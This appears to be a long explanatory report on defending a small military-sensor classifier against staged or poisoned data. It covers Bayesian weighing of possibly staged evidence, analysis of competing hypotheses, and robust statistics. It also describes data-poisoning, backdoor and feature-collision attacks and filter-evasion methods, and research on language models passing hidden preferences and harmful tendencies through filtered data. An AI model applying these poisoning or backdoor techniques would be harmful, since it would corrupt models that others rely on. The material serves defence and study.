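*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies how unanimous evidence can lower confidence. Its example is a Roman pot, found in Britain, that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay is wrong 30% of the time. However, 1% of pots, half of them British, come from makers who added the element, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

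The probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five positive results, then falls with each further positive. An untreated British pot would test positive twenty times in a row less than 0.1% of the time, but a treated pot would do so about 12% of the time. The probability of a British origin therefore drops to about 62% after twenty positives and approaches 50% with more.

The same paper applies this reasoning to police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with witnesses. If 1% of line-ups are biased so that nine in ten witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased this way, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues see the same intuition in ancient Jewish law, under which the Sanhedrin acquitted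 a defendant if all its judges found him guilty.

The analyst's position is worse, because the opponent stages warm engines only on decoys. A long run of agreeing observations can therefore push the probability below where it started, whereas in the pot example it only returns the probability to that point, because treated pots are equally common in both countries. If a real vehicle has an independent 10% chance of not looking warm on each pass, sixteen warm readings out of sixteen have a ratio of 0.9¹⁶/0.2, or 0.93, which counts slightly against the claim.

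Gunn and colleagues also note that if the test is still slightly informative about treated pots, confidence falls at first but eventually rises again as results accumulate. The analyst could look for a similarly weak clue in her recordings. For instance, a heater may cool faster than an engine block after both are switched off, and enough passes at night could show the difference.

*The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) derives a related paradox, in which further evidence for a hypothesis makes the hypothesis less probable. So people may sometimes be reasoning soundly when weak evidence for a claim leaves them less convinced of it. Psychologists had observed this effect and explained it as an error of judgement.

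### How intelligence analysts look for staging

The calculation needs a value for s, and the checklists that intelligence analysts use to look for deception can help to estimate it. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* lists four, which it credits to Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst. Each bears on a different part of the calculation:

| Checklist | Questions in the vehicle example | What the answers affect |
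|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means | Would the opponent gain from a false "real" label? Did it know when the drone would pass? Does it have heaters? | The value of s for this scene |
| Past opposition practices | How often has this opponent heated decoys before? | The value of s to start from |
| Manipulability of sources | Which channels could the opponent reach, and could one plan reach several? | Whether she may multiply the ratios |
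| Evaluation of evidence | Are there fresh tracks and radio traffic, as there should be near a running tank? | The ratios from other channels |

*JP 3-13.4*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on military deception, likewise begins with the adversary's deception doctrine, techniques, capabilities, limitations and past use of deception. Under the doctrine, staff who confirm a deception then review earlier intelligence to see what else it may have affected. If the analyst finds one heated decoy, she should therefore raise s for everything else from that flight.

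Deception planners' rules of thumb suggest where s should be higher. *FM 3-13.4* includes "Magruder's principle", that it is easier to maintain a belief the target already has than to change it. Before D-Day, the Allies knew that Hitler expected them to land at the Pas de Calais, and they reinforced that expectation. If the opponent knows what an analyst believes, a report that confirms her belief therefore deserves a higher s than one that surprises her. The manual also recommends exploiting the "law of small numbers", people's tendency to generalise from a few cases, because a deception may then need few false signals. Someone who trains a classifier on ten recordings has little choice but to generalise this way.

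Planners also try to suppress anything that contradicts their story, so missing evidence needs the same care. If the object under the net looks cold, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.792, or about 8 to 1 against its being real. But if the opponent would hide the heat of half its real vehicles, a real one would look cold 55% of the time, and the ratio would fall to about 1.4 to 1 against.

Barton Whaley, who studied historical cases of stratagem in war, later developed a "congruity" method with Busby. According to *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004), the method is to look for ways of collecting data that are likely to expose the anomalies a deception produces. The paper also draws on R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer in the Second World War, who advised examining an anomaly through several channels and at several resolutions. Jones compared both the average and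 the spread of the readings with normal data, since a faked signal may have the right average but vary too little. For example, five passes over a thermostat-controlled heater used to imitate an engine might give five nearly identical temperatures, while a real engine warms up and cools down.

### Competing hypotheses and the Battle of Midway

Richards Heuer devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the best-known procedure for weighing several explanations. The analyst lists the hypotheses along one side of a matrix and the evidence along the other, marks which evidence is inconsistent with which hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. She then checks how far the conclusion depends on a few critical pieces of evidence and lists future observations that would change it. The US Army's *Intelligence Analysis* (2020), a manual for junior and mid-level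 analysts, includes ACH among its standard techniques.

Stech and Elsässer, of the American research organisation MITRE, worried that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) could make analysts *easier* to deceive. It has them judge how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, without prompting them to ask how often the evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false. In their example, analysts detect krypton gas in a country and infer that it is enriching uranium. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, and a government might release some to frighten its neighbours.

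The same weakness appears in the vehicle example. If "real" and "decoy" are the only hypotheses, "real" wins because all five warm readings are inconsistent with "decoy" and none are inconsistent with "real". If the analyst adds "heated decoy", it ties with "real", because no reading is inconsistent with either. The matrix can't break the tie because it doesn't include the 20% or the share of netted objects that are real.

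Stech and Elsässer modified ACH to include deception among the hypotheses and to estimate both probabilities in the likelihood ratio for every item of evidence. Their software calculates the ratio for each possible observation to show what an opponent would have to hide, what it might fake and what doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses. They also separate *local* deception, such as one dishonest agent or broken sensor, from *global* deception, in which an adversary coordinates many false signals. Local faults rarely form a consistent pattern across channels, whereas a global deception should be highly consistent. Because the truth is also consistent, the analyst can't tell from consistency alone whether the tank is real.

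They illustrated the method with the Battle of Midway. In 1942, the Japanese navy planned to seize Midway Island and destroy the US Pacific Fleet. Its planners expected to surprise the Americans, whose carriers would then come to retake the island. But American codebreakers had helped to reconstruct over 90% of the plan, and false radio traffic persuaded the Japanese that the US carriers were still in the south-west Pacific. The US carriers were waiting near Midway and sank four Japanese carriers.

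Stech and Elsässer gave the planners' hypothesis a starting probability of 70% and an American ambush 9%, and divided the rest between an American failure to respond and anything else. They entered the evidence that the Japanese had before the battle into a Bayesian network, a model that combines many such probabilities. The probability of an ambush rose to 70% with the evidence available in May and to 98% with the evidence available by 3 June. To reach 98%, the evidence as a whole had to be at least 380 times as likely under an ambush as under the planners' hypothesis.

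This is a weak test of the method. Stech and Elsässer chose the input probabilities themselves, to represent what a counter-deception analyst would expect, but they did so sixty years later, knowing the outcome. The plain ACH version, which simply tallies the evidence, separated the hypotheses much less clearly. Nine items favoured the planners' hypothesis and nine opposed it, while ten favoured an ambush and seven opposed it. Most of the confidence therefore came from the probabilities the two researchers supplied. A better test would use people who don't know how each case ended, and would include cases without deception to measure how often the method raises false alarms.

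### Experiments on analysts

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the procedure (ACH) "surprisingly effective" and proven, but experiments give little support for this. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use ACH or to work without it. Each analyst judged which of four invented tribes a captive belonged to, given twelve items of evidence and each tribe's share of the population. Under Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46% and the next most likely had 31%.

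In the ACH group, 9 of the 25 analysts chose the right tribe, compared with 8 of the 24 analysts in the other group whose answers the researchers could score. A blind guess would be right a quarter of the time. More of the ACH group considered which items best separated the hypotheses (20 of 25, compared with 8 of 25), but fewer used the tribes' population shares (3, compared with 13). ACH has no step for using these shares, although they are the prior odds in Bayes' rule. Most of the ACH group also departed from the method by counting supporting evidence as well as inconsistent evidence.

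Dhami and colleagues summarise earlier, smaller experiments. One, with 24 people, found that ACH reduced bias towards a first impression only among those without experience as analysts. Another, with 27 junior engineers, found that ACH had no consistent advantage over two other techniques.

The 2019 experiment also left deception out, because the instructions said that the captive had taken a truth serum and his answers were accurate. Its results therefore concern ACH as a general aid to judgement and can't show whether the method helps people notice a staged scene. The analyst could still use the matrix to make sure she has listed "heated decoy" among her hypotheses, but she should weigh the evidence with likelihood ratios.

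### What if the 20% is wrong?

The obvious objection to all this is that nobody knows s. The 20% is a guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it:

| Probability of staging (s) | One report | Five reports staged together | Limit for any number staged together | Five channels deceived separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 59 | 100 | 190 million |
| 5% | 15 | 12 | 20 | 790,000 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 5.9 | 10 | 38,000 |
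| 20% | 4.3 | 3.0 | 5 | 1,500 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2 | 18 |

If the odds start even, a single report raises the probability that the object is real to 98% when s is 1%, but only to 64% when s is 50%. The figures in the last column are so large partly because they rest on the assumption that no single plan covers all five channels.

However, the analyst rarely needs the exact value of s. If she starts from even odds and will label an object "real" only when she is at least 90% sure, she needs a ratio of 9. One report provides that ratio if s is below about 9%, and five reports from the same scene provide it if s is below about 6.5%. With five channels that must each be deceived separately, s can be as high as 57%. She therefore only needs to judge whether s is above or below a threshold, which is much easier to do with the checklists than deciding whether it is 15% or 25%. If she can't tell,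 more passes with the thermal camera won't help, but another channel might.

An analyst who leaves s out and uses the original ratio of 90 is still guessing the value of s, because that ratio assumes s is zero. That assumption is hard to defend when the opponent knows that someone is watching.

### An opponent who knows the rule

Unlike a sensor's error rate, the staging rate s depends on what the analyst does with the reports. Suppose the opponent learns that she accepts any object that looks warm once, because she believes that s is below 9%. The opponent then has reason to heat more decoys, and s rises above 9%. If she notices and stops believing single reports, the heaters are wasted and the opponent uses fewer. In a simple game where staging takes some resources, but less than a successful deception is worth, s settles at about 9%, where she is indifferent between believing a report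 and ignoring it. A past rate of staging is therefore a poor guide to the future if she has changed her rule since. She can do more by making staging harder, for example by requiring agreement from several channels or by flying at times that the opponent can't predict.

A rule that treats unanimous reports as suspicious is also easy to exploit. If the analyst assumes that a heated decoy looks warm on every pass, then four warm readings and one cold one seem to rule out staging, and the ratio rises into the millions. An opponent who knows this will switch the heater off for one pass. She should assume that a staged scene can produce misses as often as a real one. Then no pattern of thermal camera readings can have a ratio above 1/s, which is 5 when s is 20%.

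It is also unsafe to dismiss everything that looks staged. Stech and Elsässer list a tactic called the "double play", in which the deceiver lets the truth show in a suspicious way so that the target rejects it. An opponent who knows that the analyst treats heater cables as a sign of a decoy can lay one beside a real tank. She therefore needs a separate likelihood ratio for the cable, comparing how often she would see one beside a heated decoy with how often she would see one beside a real vehicle that the opponent wanted her to ignore.

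## Filtering samples and fitting a model that a few false ones cannot move

Even after weighing each recording carefully, the analyst may not know which two of her ten are false. She can discard the recordings that look suspicious and train on the rest, which security researchers call *data sanitisation*, or she can keep all ten and fit the model so that no single recording can change it much. Discarding works only if false recordings look different from genuine ones, while limiting the influence of each recording works as long as few are false.

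### Distance tests on five recordings

The simplest filter measures how far each recording lies from the average of its class and discards the farthest ones. Suppose the analyst knows that genuine decoy recordings average 4 on the heat scale, and she discards any that are more than 2 units away. An opponent who knows the cut-off replaces an average recording with one that scores just under 6. This moves the mean by about 2/5, or 0.4, in a class of five, which is a hundred times more than the 2/500, or 0.004, it would move in a class of 500.

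In practice she would have to estimate the cut-off from the same five recordings, and one common rule then fails completely. The rule discards anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. But an extreme value drags the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, so in a set of n samples no value can lie more than

(n − 1)/√n

standard deviations from the mean. For five samples, the maximum is 1.79. If the false decoy scored 900 and the honest ones 3, 4, 4 and 5, the mean would be 183 and the standard deviation 401, and the rule would keep all five. It can't discard anything from a set of fewer than eleven.

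She can avoid this problem by comparing each recording with the other four. A decoy that scores 9 is about six standard deviations from the rest, so she would catch it. But with only four others to compare against, she has to allow a distance of about 3.6 standard deviations, if heat scores follow a bell curve and she accepts a 5% chance of rejecting any given honest recording. With 499 others, she would need to allow only 2.0. For these decoys, 3.6 standard deviations is 2.9 units, so a false decoy at 6.9 would pass. Even when all ten of her recordings are honest, she would throw away one for every two sets of ten, on average.

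### Poison designed to pass

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed that large data sets don't make filters safe either. They tested five filters, which discarded samples that

- lay far from the average of their class,
- lay far from it along the line joining the two class averages,
- fitted badly with a model trained on all the data,
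- fell outside the few directions in which most of the data varied, or
- had no close neighbours.

All five filters stopped the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, whose designers had not considered filters. The three new attacks searched for the most damaging samples that would pass each filter. They also placed false samples close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal. By adding 3% false samples, the new attacks raised the error of a linear classifier from 3% to 24% on a collection of emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

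The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's whole procedure. The analyst's opponent probably knows less, but not knowing her learning algorithm may hinder the opponent only a little. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, found that samples designed to poison one algorithm can also damage others.

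The analyst's opponent controls 20% of her training set, so in that respect it is far stronger than the attacker with 3%. But with only one false sample per class, it can't cluster false samples together. It could if a single compromised flight supplied three of her five decoys. If the three false decoys scored 9 and the two honest ones 4, the class average would be 7, and a distance test would discard the honest pair first because they are farther from the average.

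Koh and colleagues limited their study to data sets too large for anyone to inspect, and note that a human expert might spot some of the false samples. The analyst can inspect all ten of her recordings, but she may see nothing wrong with a staged scene.

### Spectral signatures

Several false samples that share a feature can give themselves away as a group even if each looks normal. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find images that an attacker had marked with a small pattern and mislabelled. Their method has five steps:

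1. Train a neural network on all the data, including any false samples.
2. For each class, take the vector of numbers that a late layer of the network produces for each image, and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which these vectors vary most.
4. Score each image by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the budget of false samples, and train again.

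The method works because the network learns to rely on the planted pattern, which separates the marked images from the rest. Tran and colleagues prove that if the averages of the false and honest samples are far enough apart, the direction of greatest variation will expose the false ones. With η as the share of false samples in the class and σ as a limit on the standard deviation in any direction, a distance of

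σ · √(6/η)

is enough. At 5%, that is about 11 standard deviations. In a standard collection with 5,000 images per class, 250 marked images taught the network to misclassify about nine in ten test images that carried the pattern. After filtering and retraining, the error rate on marked test images was usually within one percentage point of a clean network's.

*Spectral* scoring would help the analyst little, though some methods for removing backdoors, such as *SCRUB-FL* (2026), still use it. If one recording in a class is false, no other recording in that class shares its peculiarity, and five recordings are too few to estimate reliably the direction of greatest variation. Her pretrained feature extractor has also never trained on the false recordings, so training has not amplified whatever they contain. Tran and colleagues could not detect the pattern when they applied the same calculation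 to the raw images. Finally, the method removes samples even when none are false. With a budget of one, it would remove one or two of her five recordings in each class.

### Testing each sample's effect on accuracy

Nelson and colleagues used a different method to protect a spam filter, called *reject on negative impact*. The defender trains the model with and without a suspicious sample and compares the two on a hold-out set. If including the sample reduces accuracy by much more than a typical sample does, the defender rejects it. This test can catch false samples that look normal.

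The heated decoy and the hot-running tank together moved the analyst's heat-score border from 7 to 8. If she leaves out either one, the border moves back only to 7.5. A tank that scores 7.2 is still classified as a decoy in both cases, and is classified as real only if she removes both recordings. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes the general problem that samples which do little harm individually can pass the test and together cause an error. It also describes a variant that measures only the effect on one chosen target, but the defender must know the target to use it.

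She could also test every pair of recordings, since ten recordings make only 45 pairs. Her twenty test recordings are the greater obstacle, because moving the border from 8 to 7.5 changes the measured accuracy only if one of them scores between those values. Two of the twenty may also be false, and those could make an honest training recording look harmful.

*Data attribution* estimates the same kind of effect without retraining the model for every sample. It uses the model's gradients, which describe how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's output, to calculate how much each training sample contributed to a given behaviour.

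### Poison with no visible content

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through unrelated data, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount the experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Cloud's team instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations.

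Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could also pass on a preference. Their teacher model paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects, and they discarded any paraphrase that mentioned the animal or that a second model rated less than faithful. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 19 points and for eagles by 11. For elephants and wolves it rose by only two or three, and for owls the change was not statistically significant. When a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about them, the student's preference for dolphins rose by 18 points.

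A content filter removes visible traces. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a teacher model that preferred lions produced lists of names, and a filter based on a language model removed Lionel, Leo and Leon, as well as less obvious names such as Alison. But the samples may contain no visible traces. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers produced by a teacher that preferred pandas from those of a neutral model. Given one sequence from each, it would identify the teacher's 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

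Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested data attribution on this problem with three models and three animals for each. It worked well for one model and a preference for dogs. The highest-ranked 30% of samples were enough to produce the full effect, and a student trained only on low-ranked samples showed a weaker preference for dogs than the original model. The same method was much less effective for elephants on that model. In three of the nine combinations of model and animal, the best attribution method's ranking of whole samples was not detectably better than chance. Masking individual numbers or words worked better than removing whole samples, probably because the signal sits in a few numbers or words scattered across many samples. Weckbecker and colleagues also had to tell the method which preference to look for, which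 a defender often couldn't do.

Subliminal learning is real but fragile. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced it in two models but found almost no effect in a third. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) traced it to LoRA, a low-compute form of training that adds a small set of parameters and trains only those. The effect peaked at a medium number of additional parameters and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. One student named wolves about 50% of the time when given the same opening instructions as in training, but only 13% of the time without them, close to the original model's 9%. Nief and colleagues studied only models whose parameters are public, so their explanation may not cover the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect.

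All these experiments involved language models and most used about 10,000 training samples, so they give the analyst no reason to expect the same effect from two false recordings. Her feature extractor did learn from a very large data set whose origin she may know little about, but the experiments didn't test extractors for sensor recordings. They do show that a sample can look harmless and still change a model's behaviour. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and examining the model that generated it, and neither check depends on the content of the samples.

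### Estimates that one false reading cannot drag away

The analyst can limit the effect of false recordings even if she can't identify them. With a *robust estimator*, a limited number of false samples can shift the estimate only by a bounded amount. Statisticians measure the estimator's strength by the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of samples that an adversary must replace to shift the estimate arbitrarily far.

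Take the five decoys that score 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9, where the 9 is false and the honest average is 4. Four standard estimates treat them as follows:

- The *mean* is 25/5, or 5. Every reading counts equally, however extreme, so one false reading is enough to break it.
- The *trimmed mean* drops the lowest and highest readings and averages the rest. That leaves 4, 4 and 5, with an average of 4.33.
- The *median* is the middle reading, 4.
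- The *median-of-means* splits the readings into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. With the groups (3, 4), (4, 5) and (9), the averages are 3.5, 4.5 and 9, and the estimate is 4.5. Other splits into groups of two, two and one give anything from 4 to 5.

If the false decoy scored 900, only the mean would change:

| Estimate | False reading of 9 | False reading of 900 | Breakdown point |
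|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 183.2 | 1 of 5 |
| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 4.33 | 4.33 | 2 of 5 |
| Median-of-means, three groups | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 3 of 5 |

Suppose the real vehicles score 9, 10, 10, 11 and 15, where the 15 is false. Their median is 10, so a classifier that uses medians puts the border at 7, where it would be without false samples. Trimmed means put it at 7.33, and ordinary means at 8. Some few-shot classifiers apply the same kind of trimming to distances between recordings.

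Grouping recordings is useful when some share a source. Suppose the analyst has 25 recordings of decoys from five flights, 13 from one flight and three from each of the others. An opponent who compromises the largest flight controls a majority of the recordings and can put the median wherever it wants. If she averages each flight separately and takes the median of the five averages, the opponent has to compromise three flights to do the same. The drawback is that a flight with three recordings counts as much as one with 13.

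A breakdown point only describes when the damage becomes unlimited. Below that point the damage can still be large, and it is sometimes larger for the median than for the mean. For example, one make of decoy might score 2 and another 6, and the honest samples might be 2, 2, 2, 6 and 6. If the opponent replaces one of the 2s with a 6, which isn't an outlier, the median jumps from 2 to 6, while the mean rises only from 3.6 to 4.4. The median resists a small number of false samples well only if the honest ones are bunched around the middle.

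### False samples in many dimensions

A feature extractor describes each recording with hundreds of numbers, not one, and taking the median of each number separately no longer gives enough protection. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why. Suppose the vectors have d = 512 numbers, and each number varies independently among honest samples with a standard deviation of 1. The squared deviations add up, so a typical honest sample lies about √512, or 23 standard deviations, from the true average. An adversary can place all its false samples 23 standard deviations away in one direction, and none of them will be any farther out than an honest sample. Together they shift the mean by

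η · √d

which is 4.5 standard deviations when 20% of the samples are false. The median of each number separately can be wrong by a similar multiple of √d.

Since *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), statisticians have had a practical way around this. Its filter doesn't try to find every false sample. False samples scattered in random directions mostly cancel out, so it only has to find groups that pull the same way, and such groups leave a trace. If a share η of the samples shifts the mean by δ in some direction, those samples must lie δ/η away in that direction on average. They therefore increase the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in that direction by at least

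η · (δ/η)² = δ²/η

With η = 0.2, a shift of one standard deviation requires the false samples to lie five standard deviations out, and adds 5 to a variance that should be 1. The filter looks for this excess:

1. Remove samples that are extremely far from the rest.
2. Calculate the mean of the remaining samples and find the direction in which they vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is about what honest samples would produce, accept the mean and stop.
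4. Otherwise, measure how far each sample lies from the centre along that direction, and remove those in the tail if the tail contains many more samples than honest data would put there.
5. Return to step 2 with the samples that are left.

Filtering also removes honest samples in the tail. Diakonikolas and Kane set the rule in step 4 so that at least two thirds of the samples removed are false, which leaves the data cleaner after every round.

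For bell-shaped data with a known spread, the error of the final mean is at most a constant times

√(d/n) + η · √(log(1/η))

where n is the number of samples. The first term is ordinary sampling error, which would be there without an adversary. The second term is the damage that remains after filtering, and it doesn't depend on d. At η = 0.2 it is about 0.25, compared with 4.5 for the plain mean. No method can get it below a constant times η, for the same reason that no method could tell rules A and B apart. If the analyst knows only that the variance is limited, and not the shape of the distribution, the second term becomes √η, or about 0.45.

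### Ten samples in 512 dimensions

With ten samples and 512 dimensions, the sampling term is

√(512/10) = 7.2

standard deviations, nearly thirty times the 0.25 that the filter leaves. For the five samples of a single class it is 10.1. The guarantee is empty at this size. To bring the sampling term down to η would take d/η² samples, or 12,800, even if all the constants were 1. According to *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), estimating the spread as well takes on the order of d²/η², which would be about 6.6 million.

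The filter also stops working as a detector. In step 3, it compares the largest variance with the value of about 1 that plentiful honest data would show. Ten honest samples in 512 dimensions vary so irregularly that their largest variance is around 65, so the filter would start removing them. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, observed this with 200 samples in 500 dimensions, some of them false. The plain mean was wrong by 2.74 standard deviations and the original filter by 17.06. When they raised the threshold to allow for the small sample, to

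(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²

where t is a safety margin, the error fell to 1.69. If a tenth of the samples were false, their default setting, the 180 honest ones alone would have had an error of about √(500/180), or 1.67. The corrected filter thus removed nearly all the harm the adversary had done, and what remained was sampling error, which no filter can remove. But the proof behind the new threshold requires at least 16 samples and no more than 16 dimensions per sample. The analyst has ten samples and 51 dimensions for each.

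Her opponent can exploit the large number of dimensions. In a class of five, each honest recording lies about 25 standard deviations from the average of the other four. A false recording can lie equally far away but straight towards the other class, which moves its own class's average five standard deviations in that direction. An honest recording at the same distance would typically move the average only 0.2 standard deviations in that direction, because nearly all of its deviation is in the other 511 dimensions.

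If she knew beforehand which direction separates real vehicles from decoys, the false recording would be obvious because it would deviate by 25 standard deviations along that direction. Using only that direction (d = 1) would also reduce the sampling term for ten recordings from 7.2 to 0.32. Her knowledge of the direction may come from physics, as with a heat score that measures how an engine warms up, or from older recordings of similar objects. She shouldn't work it out from the ten recordings themselves, because the false ones would affect the result.

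Weaker knowledge helps too. Anderson and Phillips point out that the squared sampling error depends on the total variance of the data divided by n, not on the number of dimensions as such. If old recordings show that the extractor's output has a total variance of 5 instead of 512, because most of the 512 numbers hardly vary, the error for ten samples is √(5/10), or 0.7. *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering* (2019) studies the case where all but a few coordinates of the average are zero, but the statistician doesn't know which. With s relevant coordinates, the sampling term is roughly √(s · log(d)/n) if the method can find them, or 1.4 for three coordinates and ten samples. Not knowing which coordinates matter therefore increases the error a good deal, but much less than treating all 512 as equally important would.

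A classifier can do well in practice without these guarantees. If the extractor puts the two classes 60 standard deviations apart, shifting an average by five does little harm. She can't count on such a wide gap for a new kind of decoy designed to resemble a real vehicle.

### The cost when nothing is false

Anyone judging a filter should check how it performs on clean data, because a defence that rejects everything stops every attack. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports tests of seven defensive configurations for a system that answers questions about building rules from a collection of documents, into which an attacker has slipped false ones. Six configurations met the target for blocking attacks, but some of these did so by refusing to answer most questions, which lowered accuracy on clean data by 58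 to 74 percentage points. The usual measure does not show this loss, because it counts a refusal as a failed attack. The false documents were not training samples, but a training filter that discards nearly everything would score just as well for removing poison.

Robust estimates are also less precise than the mean when every reading is genuine, though for a single heat score the loss is modest. If five genuine readings follow a bell curve, the typical error is 0.45 standard deviations for their mean, 0.48 for the trimmed mean and 0.54 for the median. The trimmed mean of five readings is therefore about as precise as the ordinary mean of 4.4, and the median about as precise as the mean of 3.5. With the trimmed mean, the analyst loses the equivalent of about half a recording per class and is protected against one false recording. With the median, she loses about one and a half and is protected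 against two.

Anderson and Phillips found the same pattern in high dimensions. On clean data, none of the robust methods noticeably beat the plain mean, and most matched it. The coordinate-by-coordinate median and the median-of-means did slightly worse, and fell further behind as the number of dimensions increased. Methods that always discard a set share of the data, such as the trimmed mean, became much less accurate when the experimenters raised the assumed number of false samples. An analyst who sets k too high out of caution therefore loses accuracy even if nobody has tampered with her data.

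Using medians or a distance test can make the classifier miss a rare kind of real vehicle. That error may matter most to her, and averages over bell curves don't show it. Suppose all ten recordings are honest, the decoys again centre on 4, and the five real vehicles are four tanks that score 10, 10, 10 and 11 and a rocket launcher that scores 6.8. Means put the border at 6.78, so the classifier narrowly labels the launcher real, but medians put it at 7, so the launcher is labelled a decoy. The median gives the only launcher in the set no more weight than it would give a false recording, and a distance test would probably have discarded it.

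## Classifying from a handful of examples with certified predictions

Learning theory gives no useful guarantee about the average error of a classifier trained on ten recordings. But the analyst may mainly want to know whether one particular object would have been classified the same way if nobody had tampered with the training data. She can often prove that it would, with arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

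### Why five samples can be enough

Five samples per class can be enough because the pretrained feature extractor has already learned which differences between inputs tend to matter. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million images. Such models usually group similar objects together, even in categories nobody labelled for them, so the five samples only have to show where each class lies.

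Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, describe two standard ways to use the extractor's output. A *prototype classifier* is the nearest-average method that the analyst already uses. It represents each class by the average of its vectors, or *prototype*,

e_c = (1/K) · Σ g(x_i)

where g(x_i) is the vector for the i-th sample of class c and K is the number of samples in the class. A *linear probe* instead trains a flat boundary that separates the labelled vectors.

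In *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering*, Tan, Chong and colleagues (2020) tested two classifiers related to the prototype classifier, using five classes and five images of each. The classifiers were right 73% and 79% of the time on photographs of everyday objects, and 84% and 89% of the time on photographs of birds. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The analyst may not do as well, because sensor recordings of military vehicles look much less like an extractor's training data than photographs of birds do.

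Two false recordings can move the prototypes far enough to change a label, as they did with the heat scores. Suppose a launcher's vector lies 5 units from the average of the real vehicles and 10 from the average of the decoys. The opponent replaces a typical decoy recording with one whose vector matches the launcher's, which moves the decoy average a fifth of the way towards the launcher, to a distance of 8. It also replaces a recording of a real vehicle with one whose vector lies 20 units farther from the launcher, on the far side of the real average. This moves the real average 4 units away, to a distance of 9. The launcher is now closer to the decoy average, so it is classified as a decoy.

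### Attacks on the support set

The opponent can produce the false decoy in this example with a *feature collision*, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Shafahi and others. The attacker takes a genuine decoy recording and searches for a small change δ that minimises

‖g(x + δ) − g(x_test)‖ + λ · ‖δ‖

The first term brings the altered recording's vector close to the launcher's, and the second keeps the change small enough to go unnoticed. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The recording still looks like a decoy, and its label is correct.

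An early attack on support sets dates from 2020. As Tan and colleagues describe it, Xu and others assumed the attacker can't see how the classifier labels new inputs. The attacker therefore alters the support images to increase the classifier's error on the support set itself, hoping the errors will carry over to new images.

Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier. The classifier they attacked adjusts its feature extractor to each support set, so a false sample can change the features as well as shift an average. They altered a fifth of the images in every class, changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range, and optimised all the changes together. Accuracy on new images fell from 65% to 14% for a collection of small photographs, from 79% to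 7% for aircraft, and from 90% to 69% for handwritten digits.

The analyst's opponent also controls a fifth of each class. However, some support sets in these experiments contained hundreds of images, so the attacker could coordinate dozens of false ones rather than one per class.

The attack also depended on knowing the extractor. Oldewage and colleagues tested the altered images on a second classifier, whose extractor had learned from the same data under similar conditions. With half of the support set altered, and much larger changes to each image, its accuracy fell only from 40% to 29%, while the original classifier's fell from 55% to 4%. In a variant of the attack that altered only a fifth of the support set, the second classifier's accuracy fell from 55% to 52%. They concluded that the attack needs a high proportion of poisoned samples to work well. A method that altered each image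 separately used less computation and transferred about as well as the coordinated attack.

This is mildly encouraging for an analyst whose opponent can't find out which extractor she uses, though many people use the same few public ones. An opponent who stages scenes has even less control, because they can choose where to put a heater but not the value of each pixel.

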